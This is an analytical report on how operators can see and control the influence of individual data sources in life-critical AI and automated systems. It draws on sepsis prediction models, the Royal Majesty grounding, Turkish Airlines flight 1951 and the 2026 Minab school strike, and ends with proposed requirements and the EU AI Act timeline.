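# Seeing and controlling how much each data source influences AI in life-critical decisions

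## What it means for a decision to rest on a data source

Many AI systems that support life-critical decisions combine data from several sources into one output. A data source is anything identifiable that supplies information to the system, whether a sensor, a database, a document, a human report or a body of training data. A hospital system may merge heart rates, blood tests and nurses' notes into a risk score. An air-defence system may merge radar tracks, transponder signals and intelligence reports into a label, friendly or hostile. The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as a clinician, pilot, watch officer, targeting officer or dispatcher. Operators usually see the output but not the mix of data behind it.

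To handle such a mixture sensibly, operators need two abilities. Observability is the ability to find out, in time to act, which sources influenced an output, how much, and what condition they were in. Source control is the ability to exclude a source, or change its weight, and get a new output. Engineers, clinicians and psychologists have all worked on parts of this problem, often using the same words for different things, so it helps to define the terms with one example.

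### One warning on one ward

The ward alarm is a hypothetical hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses four data sources: vital signs from bedside monitors, laboratory results, nursing notes and clinicians' orders. Every 15 minutes, a model turns the latest data on each patient into a score from 0 to 100. If the score is 40 or above, the nurse's phone rings.

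At 03:15 the phone rings about a 68-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days ago. The model has given him a score of 62. His heart rate is 104 and his temperature is 37.9 °C. His last blood test, from the previous morning, showed a slightly raised white cell count. A note from 01:00 describes him as restless and sore, and the surgeon's routine order for preventive antibiotics is still open. He is breathing 18 times a minute, but an electrode on his chest has come loose, so the monitor is counting his movements as breaths and reports an alarming rate of 32. With the correct rate, the model would have scored him 31 and the phone would not have rung.

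The nurse sees only "sepsis risk 62" and a protocol that requires blood cultures, a lactate test and a call to the doctor.

Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, sells a similar sepsis model that produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated its second version on 198,494 hospital encounters. The model's inputs include diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. Where the record held no entry for oxygen delivery, the system filled in "room air". That default is sensible for most patients, but if nobody charted a patient's oxygen mask, it makes an oxygen level that depends on the mask look healthy.

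### Reliance, dependence, and reliance at one remove

A nurse relies on the ward alarm, which depends on the monitor, so she also relies on the monitor, whether or not she knows it. Each of these three relations can go wrong while the other two look fine.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator can rely on a system without trusting it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong and that the algorithm was not accounting for her patient's leukaemia. Overriding the alert required a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, relying on the alert even though she did not trust it.

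Dependence is a property of the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence. The paper defines trust as "accepted dependence", an engineering sense quite unlike Lee and See's, and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. The fewer means A has of tolerating B's failures, the greater its trust in B. The ward alarm doesn't check the monitor's respiratory rate against anything else, so by this measure its designers trusted the monitor a great deal, perhaps without noticing.

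Developers sometimes disclose that a model depends on a particular data source. Epic advises customers to disregard its sepsis model's scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed that advice at four American health systems and had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis, because without the blood count those patients had no usable score before sepsis began.

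The operator's reliance on each source follows from the other two relations, and it changes from case to case. If the respiratory rate had made no difference to the score at 03:15, the nurse would not have been relying on the electrode, whatever the design documents show about the model in general. She has no way to tell whether it made a difference, and people in her position tend to guess. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press report on another sepsis system, describes what a researcher named Elish found among staff who could not see why the system flagged a patient. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the record for keywords. One doctor advised colleagues to trust the system, reasoning that it was probably smarter than clinicians.

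This indirect reliance is especially odd when the data are clinicians' orders. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects infection. If the order raises the sepsis score, a nurse who takes the alarm as a second opinion is getting the doctor's opinion back. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* relays an account, not peer-reviewed, of a sepsis algorithm that performed well on past records but less well in use for this reason. Wong and colleagues list antibiotics among the predictors in the first version of Epic's sepsis model and name them as a possible cause of its poor performance. The timing of a test can also reflect a clinician's worry. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, developers of an early-warning system found a strong signal in the mere existence of certain measurements, such as a white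 blood count taken at 2 a.m.

It is unclear how far Epic's second version still relies on such signals. When Dutta and colleagues discarded every prediction made after the first lactate order, the model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without; 0.5 is guessing.) But discarding predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower it. Wong and colleagues, using a somewhat different method, found drops of only 0.01 to 0.03 when they measured the model against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

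### Good on average, wrong tonight

Suppose the hospital has tested the ward alarm and found it right in 90% of cases. Suppose also that the respiratory reading is faulty in 2% of cases, and that in those cases the alarm is right only 40% of the time. In the other 98% it must then be right about 91% of the time:

0.98 × 0.91 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.90

For a patient with a loose electrode, the alarm is less accurate than a coin toss. Yet fixing every loose electrode in the hospital would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be lost in the noise of a validation study.

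*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys what people need to know before accepting a machine's advice. It points out that a test accuracy of 99% does not help anyone decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the machine gets wrong. Nor does the figure show whether the present case resembles the test cases, and a faulty data source is one of the more common reasons it might not.

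### How much a source counts, and how much it should

Source influence is how much an output depends on a source, measured by how the output changes when someone removes or alters that source. At 03:15, correcting the respiratory rate moves the score by 31 points. Removing or replacing a source and recomputing the output is called ablation. The choice of replacement matters because using no reading, a normal reading or the true reading can give three different answers.

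Warranted weight is how much a source should count, given its accuracy, age, condition and independence from the other sources. The white cell count is accurate but most of a day old, so it should count for less than a fresh one. The respiratory reading should get no weight. If an assistant had copied the figure of 32 from the monitor into the nursing notes, the note would look like a second source, but it should get no weight either. Warranted weight also depends on the patient. Leukaemia distorts the white cell count, so a count that is good evidence of infection in most people is poor evidence in someone like Beebe's patient.

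The error to look for is a gap between how much a source influences a decision and how much weight it warrants. In the 03:15 case a bad source counts heavily, but a good source can also count too little. Two beds along, a woman's lactate result comes back at 4.2 mmol/L, a worrying level. The laboratory renamed the test last week and the model no longer recognises the code, so this sound, urgent result has no influence on her score. The score is 22, and nobody's phone rings. This kind of error is harder to catch because no alert prompts anyone to check.

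A source can strongly influence a decision without being faulty. If a fresh, accurate lactate result raises a score from 20 to 70, the system is working as it should. A broken thermometer that doesn't affect the score is a maintenance problem. The operator therefore needs to know both which sources are most influential and which are faulty.

Calibrated reliance on something rises and falls with its reliability in the case at hand. The nurse who counts the man's breaths, gets 18 and discounts the warning shows calibrated reliance. The opposite is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to report. Treating the man for sepsis after counting 18 breaths would be an example of the first kind, and passing the woman's bed because the phone is quiet, even though her lactate result is on the screen, would be an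 example of the second.

The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Cancro and colleagues trace it to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways of failing to do this. "Misuse" is relying too much on automation, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that would help. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They also used "abuse" to mean automating a task without regard for what happens to the people left working alongside the machine.

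Besides calibration (trust that matches capability), Lee and See asked for trust with high functional specificity, which follows the capability of each sub-function and mode, and high temporal specificity, which follows capability from moment to moment. They wrote about the parts of an automated system, but the idea extends easily to its data sources. A nurse who generally trusts an alarm but distrusts it tonight because of one electrode has trust that is specific in both senses.

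### Three routes into an output

All four of the ward alarm's sources are live inputs, meaning data supplied for the case at hand. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that searches the hospital's guidelines for relevant passages, then writes two sentences of advice under each warning. Those passages are retrieved documents, and an outdated guideline can make the advice wrong even when every live input is correct. Context attribution means estimating which passages caused a given statement.

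Training data, the past cases developers use to set a model's parameters, influence decisions in a third way. They affect every score without appearing in the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals trained their copy of the Epic model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. In Wong and colleagues' study, each of four health systems tuned the model on its own past patients, and the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases then ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A score of 30 would have exceeded the threshold at two of the four. The sites' patients and working habits also differed, so training data may not fully explain the range. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how an output would differ if some of the training data had been absent.

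During a shift, an operator can check some of these routes by counting breaths or opening a guideline, but she can do nothing about the training data, which are the responsibility of whoever buys or approves the system. Clinicians still ask about training data. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock decision-support screens. Participants wanted to know which variables the model had used, where its data came from, and what was in trusted references such as practice guidelines. One doctor asked about sample size and whether the data were local or national. The evidence is limited by the small sample and the use of mock screens. Participants also did not distinguish between the algorithm, the explanation and the screen, so a complaint that "the system" is wrong could refer to any of them.

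### Information that resembles source influence

Designers often offer operators one of the items below instead of source influence. Each is useful, but none can replace another.

| Kind of information | What the nurse might see at 03:15 | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Source influence | Corrected respiratory rate: score 31 instead of 62 | Whether the corrected score is right |
| Confidence | "40% chance of sepsis" | Which sources produced the figure |
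| Provenance (the record of data's origin, collection time and processing) | "Chest electrodes, 03:14, no error logged" | Whether the reading affected the score |
| Citation | "Respiratory rate 32", printed under the score | Whether the reading drove the score or merely agrees with it |

Confidence causes the most trouble, partly because a risk score looks like a measure of confidence. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk. Researchers also use the word inconsistently. Cancro and colleagues point to two studies that seem to agree that "confidence" affects trust, but one meant past accuracy and the other meant how closely the present case matched the training data. Their own scheme lists influence, confidence, uncertainty and past performance separately.

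A citation is faithful if it identifies a source that influenced the output, not merely one that agrees with it. A language model can write a correct sentence and cite a guideline that supports it, even though the sentence came from its training data.

### The case for judging only the whole system

A hospital could reasonably reject most of this. It could validate the ward alarm as a whole on its own patients, tell nurses how often the alarm is right, and ask them to rely on it to that degree. On this view, judging electrodes and laboratory codes is an engineer's job, and nurses shouldn't have to do it while other patients wait.

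There are good reasons not to have nurses check the data sources behind every alert. Lee and See start from the premise that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. Wong and colleagues found that only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. They recommend local validation, silencing repeat alerts, and workflows such as team huddles and bedside screening, but they do not recommend that nurses inspect the model's inputs. One reason may be the workload, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Spending thirty seconds on the sources of each alert would add 10 to 18 minutes of work per true case. Looking at the sources may also lead a nurse to dismiss a correct warning.

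The weakness of relying on a track record is that it averages over many cases, so a nurse has the same reason to trust a score whether the electrode is attached or hanging loose. Defenders of this view can answer that software should catch the loose electrode before any score reaches her, and they are right where software can do so. The disagreement is therefore about how many source failures the system can detect unaided, and whether the operator has any information about the sources that the system lacks.

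A nurse on a ward often has information that can help in deciding how to respond to an alert. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a Nevada nurse named Adam Hart refuses to give intravenous fluids to a woman flagged for sepsis, because he has seen her dialysis catheter and fears the fluid will end up in her lungs. A physician steps in and orders a drug instead. Hart objected to the treatment, not the data behind the alert, so the case doesn't show that a list of sources would have helped him, but it does show what a person at the bedside can add. The nurse at 03:15 can count a patient's breaths for a minute, but she has no reason to do that instead of taking his temperature again.

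## Three accidents in which operators misjudged their data sources

The officers on the bridge of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995 were in much the same position as the nurse at 03:15. A second instrument within their reach could have corrected them, but the display in front of them gave them no reason to check it. The pilots of an airliner approaching Amsterdam in 2009 had a similar problem with a pair of altimeters. Both crews used conventional automation, which follows fixed rules written by engineers and involves no AI. AI was part of the process that led the American military to fire missiles at a school in Iran in 2026, although accounts differ on how much it mattered. Investigators have published detailed explanations of the ship and airliner accidents, but most of what the public knows about the school strike comes from leaks.

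### A ship 17 miles from where its officers thought it was

The Royal Majesty was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. The trouble began 52 minutes after departure, when the antenna cable of the satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver came apart at its connection, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the ship's owner, Majesty Cruise Line. The cable was exposed in an area where people sometimes walked, but investigators could not establish why it failed.

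Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. It does not account for wind, current or sea. The autopilot steered by these estimates, so it did not correct the drift when an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track. On the evening of 10 June the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

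After the failure, the receiver marked every position it sent as invalid. A second letter, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association, explains why the marker had no effect. Ships' instruments exchange data in a standard format, and each message includes a code for the kind of instrument that sent it. The format had no code for dead reckoning, so Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the GPS code and assumed that any device using the data would check the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, chose not to have it check the marker. The company assumed that a message with a GPS code would contain a GPS position, and that a failed receiver would send either a blank or a position that had stopped changing. Dead-reckoned positions are neither blank nor unchanging, so the autopilot accepted them.

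The Board attributed this mismatch to the standard but also concluded that STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard, should have programmed the autopilot to check the marker. Anyone who buys a system made of several suppliers' parts can run into the same problem, because one product may have information about a source's condition that never reaches the next.

The officers had almost no chance of seeing the change. A third letter, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, reports that the central console switched from GPS positions to dead-reckoned ones with no perceptible difference. The receiver sounded a one-second alarm and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in very small characters, but it was in the chart room behind the console, so the officers probably could not hear the alarm or notice the letters.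 The receiver also had a switch for a loud, continuous external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. Even an officer who saw "DR" might not have understood it. The owner had bought none of the training that STN Atlas offered, and most of the officers seem not to have known that the receiver could switch to dead reckoning.

Their trust in the console affected how they read everything else. At about 19:00 the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west. He did not check it by eye, and later explained that the information on the console had made this unnecessary. The false position led him to misidentify the buoy, which then seemed to confirm the position. A clinician would make the same mistake by treating a respiratory rate in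 the nursing notes as independent evidence when it had been copied from the monitor.

The second officer, who took the next watch, failed to see the next buoy but told the ship's master that he had. Lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. He also did not look at the ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio transmitters on land, although he knew it was accurate in those waters. The radar was set to a range of 6 miles, and a 12-mile setting would have shown him Nantucket.

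A better display would probably have helped, though it is hard to say how much it would have helped the second officer, who reported a buoy he had not seen and might also have disregarded a label reading "dead reckoning". The Board's statement of probable cause lists the watch officers' overreliance on the automation first, then poor training and poor design, and finally the second officer's inaction. But the console was misleading from the first hour of the voyage, long before he ignored the strange lights. The Board concluded that an external alarm, or one that someone had to silence, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It also thought that an automatic comparison of the GPS and Loran-C positions might have prevented the grounding.

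### An airliner that took its height from the faulty altimeter

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009, killing nine people. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. The right one read correctly, but the left one read −7 feet when the aircraft had just started descending from 2,000 feet.

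Dekker (2009) reconstructed the approach for the Dutch Safety Board in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*. Air traffic controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet, so it was above the glideslope, the radio beam that aircraft follow down to the runway. To get back to the beam, the pilots had to descend and slow down at the same time, which calls for idle engine power. They selected a new descent mode, and the autothrottle, the system that controls engine power, moved the thrust levers to idle. For the next 70 seconds, the aircraft behaved as the pilots would have expected.

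The autothrottle had gone to idle for a different reason. The altimeter reading was below 2,000 feet, the wing flaps were extended more than 12.5 degrees, and the aircraft was no longer holding its altitude. Together these conditions triggered a mode called "retard flare", which normally starts just before the wheels touch the ground in an automatic landing. In this mode the autothrottle does not maintain the selected speed or protect the aircraft from flying too slowly. If the pilots push the thrust levers forward, it pulls them back. Dekker notes that the autothrottle was operating as if the aircraft were landing, while the autopilot, a separate system, was still flying it along the beam.

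The cockpit display showed "RETARD", as it also does in an ordinary descent mode. If the autothrottle had been working as usual, the display would have read "MCP SPD", but Dekker doubts that the first officer, on his 17th flight leg in a 737, would have readily recalled that. No light or warning flag indicated that an altimeter was faulty.

The pilots knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter, because they had discussed it earlier in the descent. But they had reason to think it no longer mattered. They had engaged the right-hand autopilot, which took its instructions from the right-hand flight computer, which had its own altimeter. According to Dekker, Boeing's training and documentation for pilots suggested that this was enough to protect the automation. Nothing in these materials revealed that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot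 was engaged, or that on 737s of this generation from before 2005 it did not compare that height with the other altimeter's. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, so inexperience does not explain why he didn't know this.

The pilots had source control, in the sense used for the ward alarm, over half of the system. Choosing the right-hand autopilot stopped the bad altimeter from affecting the steering, but its readings still controlled the engines. Such partial control can be more dangerous than none, because operators may stop worrying about a source they have already identified as faulty.

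The aircraft's speed then fell below the landing speed for thirty seconds while the crew finished the landing checklist. To catch the problem, they had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the mode on the display had not changed. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen, especially when the automation has so far behaved as they expected. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when an aircraft is close to stalling, finally alerted them, but too late for this crew to recover.

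Some possible remedies are cheap. A display reading "autothrottle height: left altimeter, −7 ft" would have looked obviously wrong to pilots at 2,000 feet. Separate labels for the two "RETARD" modes might have helped, if the pilots knew what the difference meant. The pilots could also have disconnected the autothrottle and set the engine power by hand. That required no new equipment, but they needed to know that the autothrottle depended on the faulty altimeter.

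After the accident, the manufacturer in effect told crews to distrust the automation and watch it more closely. Dekker objects that this contradicts decades of research and still lets a single fault cause a crash. Defenders of closer monitoring could fairly answer that the airspeed was on display throughout, and that pilots must watch their speed whatever the state of the altimeters. But the airspeed gave the crew only a late chance to intervene, whereas a sentence in the manual could have helped them before the approach began. Dekker's account of what the pilots believed is a reconstruction. He says only that they "may have" chosen the right-hand autopilot to avoid the fault, and warns that evidence of what people did never fully settles why they did it.

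### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

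By early October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its report on the strike. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, citing Bloomberg, says that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Accounts of what happened inside the military therefore come almost entirely from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame towards or away from a command, agency or contractor. American responsibility is better established. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, says NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible.

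The source that failed was a US military database record that still classified the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to a Guard naval base, and SAN, an American news site, reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, created the strike coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

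*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), another Bloomberg report, says that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. The US Government Accountability Office described it in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years behind schedule.

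In a July letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) expressed concern that the school was on the "lists of verified targets". If it was, the word "verified" could have falsely reassured officers, because it does not show when anyone last checked.

The record then went into the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir makes for the military. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how commanders can use it with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Before this attack, Maven reduced much of the work of preparing such lists from hours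 to several minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

According to the same officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. The staff seem to have made a reassuring guess about how the software worked, much as the nurse guessed that a sepsis system searched the record for keywords.

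A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to an understanding that differs from the contract. Another unnamed person said that since the strike Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. If that is true, the check was technically feasible, but this does not mean that Palantir had a duty to provide it before February.

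According to CNN's sources, however, the Pentagon's target-development system did contain alerts that records needed rechecking, and senior commanders set them aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites until last. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could join the strike list. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats two sources' claim that commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Centcom declined to comment on CNN's original report because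 its investigation was continuing.

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said staff waited for a warning that never came, while those who spoke to CNN said commanders overrode warnings. Both accounts could be right if staff working in Maven did not see the alerts that commanders saw in another system. Information about a data source's condition would then have been lost between two products, as it was on the Royal Majesty. This is conjecture, and only the Pentagon's report is likely to settle it.

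Accounts of AI's role also differ. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list, and left open whether AI had played a part. Bloomberg's later sources listed overreliance on AI among several causes. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a system that played no part in creating an error can still make people less likely to catch it. The false classification was years old and would have been false whether or not the list was computerized. The more plausible criticism of Maven is that it left less time for someone to recheck the classification, and that some staff assumed the system had already checked it.

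Staff cuts are another possible explanation. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Officials told Bloomberg that these reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and that it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school. Haste and missing staff could explain most of what happened without any reference to AI, but they would not excuse it. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

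### Four failures that need different repairs

The three cases contain four distinct failures, because Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts of Minab describe different ones.

| Failure | Case | What the operators saw | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Royal Majesty | A position display that looked the same after the satellite signal was lost | The source of the position on the console, and an alarm that someone had to silence |
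| Dependence unknown | Turkish Airlines 1951 | A left altimeter that they knew to be faulty, and an ordinary-looking "RETARD" | A statement in the manual or on the display that the autothrottle used that altimeter |
| Warning absent | Minab, according to Bloomberg's sources | A recommended target, with no alert from Maven that its record was out of date | The date of the last check beside each target, and a link to the analyst's remarks |
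| Warning ignored | Minab, according to CNN's sources | Alerts that records were out of date | Time to check the site again, or a commander willing to leave it off the list |

A fix for one of these failures may not help with another. The 737's pilots already knew that the left altimeter was faulty, so a clear warning in the cockpit would have given them no new information. They needed to know how the altimeter was connected to the engines. At Minab, a diagram showing that Maven drew on MIDB would have helped little, because the problem was one record among thousands. Requirements for a new system therefore have to name the failure that each display or control is meant to prevent.

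The overridden warnings at Minab are the hardest to deal with, because the operators already had the information a designer would have wanted to give them. CNN's sources blamed haste, but the form of the warning may also have contributed. If much of the intelligence was over ten years old, alerts about age would have appeared on a great many records, most of them presumably for sites that were still military. Such an alert does not distinguish a school from a barracks. The analyst's remarks did concern this particular building, but they were in the unconnected tool, so if both sets of leaks are accurate, commanders had the alert about age but not the analyst's remarks.

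They also had few good ways to respond. Bloomberg reports that when the military set out to update several thousand old target records for North Korea in 2017, the critical ones took more than a year. On the eve of an attack, many flagged sites could in practice only be struck using old data or not struck at all. Because a senior officer had to approve each one, that decision fell to people who were also in a hurry to supply targets.

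Something similar happened on a smaller scale on the bridge of the Royal Majesty. The console hid the loss of the satellite signal, but the second officer heard the lookout report a flashing red light and still kept to his course. Making a source's condition visible helps only if the person who sees it has the time, authority and inclination to act. According to CNN, the commanders who overrode the warnings already had the power to keep the school off the list.

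## Setting requirements from hazards, law and safety standards

A useful requirement is based on a particular harmful decision and specifies something a tester can check. A hospital buying the ward alarm might instead ask its supplier for "full transparency about data sources". The supplier could meet that request with a long manual describing every input, which would not help the nurse at 03:15. The hospital could not show that the supplier had failed, because the request doesn't define what would count as failure.

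### Working back from the harmful decision

The analysis of a system that combines data sources has four steps: naming the harmful decision, naming the source failure that could cause it, working out how long the operator has to respond, and stating what they must see or do in that time.

On the same ward, a 54-year-old woman is recovering from a kidney operation. At 02:00 her heart rate is 112 and her temperature is 38.5 °C. Her last lactate result, a healthy 1.1 mmol/L, is from a sample taken at 06:00 the previous morning. The model keeps using each laboratory result until a newer one arrives, so it treats this 20-hour-old figure as current. It gives her a score of 33, which is below the threshold of 40, but would give her 47 without the lactate result.

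The harmful decision is to leave her alone. It is easy to miss in a hazard analysis because nobody consciously makes it when the phone stays quiet and the nurse attends to someone else.

The source failure is an old, normal lactate result that is treated as new. The description needs to be this specific because other lactate failures need different remedies. For example, showing the result's age would not reveal that a renamed test code had left the model with no result, or that a swapped blood sample had given it another patient's result.

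To work out the time, suppose the hospital wants antibiotics running within 60 minutes of a patient's deterioration. Up to 15 minutes may pass before the model recalculates. The laboratory needs 25 to run a new lactate test, and the doctor needs 10 to review the patient and start treatment. The nurse has what is left:

60 − 15 − 25 − 10 = 10 minutes

In those 10 minutes she has to read any message, reach the bed and draw blood, so she can spare perhaps half a minute for reading.

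The obvious remedy is a time stamp on the alert screen, but it would not help here, because no alert has sent her to that screen. The system has to contact her, show that the low score depends on an old result, and give her a quick way to order a new test. The requirement could read:

> If a patient's score is below 40 but would be 40 or above without a lactate result that is more than 6 hours old, the system sends the nurse a message within one minute of calculating the score. The message shows the result's age and both scores, and includes a button for ordering a repeat test.

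People can argue with every number in this requirement, which is an advantage over "full transparency". Clinicians have to choose the six-hour limit, and they would allow longer for a measurement that changes slowly. Testers can replay old patient records with altered time stamps, then count the missed messages and the needless ones. The system has to compare the score with one calculated "without that result". If it used a typical normal lactate for the comparison instead, it would find almost no difference, because the old result was itself normal, and it would send no message.

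The hospital should consider whether software can remove the hazard before asking anything of the nurse. If the model ignored lactate results more than six hours old, the woman's score would be 47 and the phone would ring. Either design interrupts the nurse once for a patient like this, but a full alarm starts the whole sepsis protocol, while the message only prompts the nurse to get a lactate test. I expect hospitals to disagree about which is better. Either way, the specification must limit how many extra interruptions a nurse receives per shift.

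### Seven requirements

Repeating the exercise for other source failures, including those in the three accidents, leads to seven requirements. They are this report's synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has issued them as a set.

1. The system lists the sources it used for an output and those it expected but did not receive. A nurse could then see that a renamed lactate test had never reached the model.
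2. It shows each source's age and status. Status includes faults, such as a loose electrode, and substitutions, such as dead reckoning in place of a satellite position.
3. It shows how much each source changed this particular output, with the likely error of the method that produced the figure. A source that seems to add 5 points, give or take 10, may have added nothing.
4. It warns the operator when an influential source is degraded or when another source contradicts it.
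5. It lets the operator exclude a source or change its weight, and get a new output, within the time available for the decision. The exclusion has to reach every part of the system, unlike the 737 crew's choice of autopilot.
6. It logs all of this, including the warnings it gave and anything the operator changed.
7. The supplier or buyer proves, in a test with real operators, that they make better decisions with these features than without them.

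Limiting warnings to influential inputs keeps their number manageable. A system like Maven has so many inputs that some will be out of date at any moment. If it warned about every one, operators would soon set the warnings aside, as commanders reportedly did with age alerts before the Minab strike. The lactate message avoids this by appearing only when the old result could determine whether the phone rings. However, this approach relies on an estimate of influence, and a bad estimate can suppress a warning the operator needs. For a few faults, such as a disconnected antenna, it is safer to warn regardless of estimated influence.

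The same seven requirements can produce very different designs, depending on how much time the user has. A targeting officer with two days can read a list of sources and question an analyst. A pilot on final approach may have time only to read one line of text and flip one switch, so the full list belongs in the log.

The first six requirements are necessary even though the seventh demands better decisions, because source failures are rare. If the respiratory reading is faulty in 2% of cases, a trial of 500 ordinary decisions will contain only about 10 such faults, too few to show much. Testers therefore have to introduce faults deliberately, and they need a list of plausible source failures to know which ones. Specifying only the result and letting the supplier choose the design would still have an advantage, since it would spare nurses from displays that satisfy a specification but slow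 them down. The test should therefore be able to overrule the other requirements, and the hospital should remove any display that makes nurses' decisions worse.

### Documents for buyers and facts for operators

Laws and standards on these systems contain two kinds of duty that are easy to confuse. A documentation duty requires the supplier to describe the system in general, for example by stating that the model uses lactate results. An output duty requires the system to show the operator information about the current case, for example that the patient's lactate result is 20 hours old. Documentation can be enough when the danger lies in the design, as it did with the 737's autothrottle, but an operator can't learn from a manual that a particular electrode has come loose.

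### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems for dispatching emergency services. Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them (EUR-Lex lists it as in force; *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the rules on uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The later date probably applies to the ward alarm.

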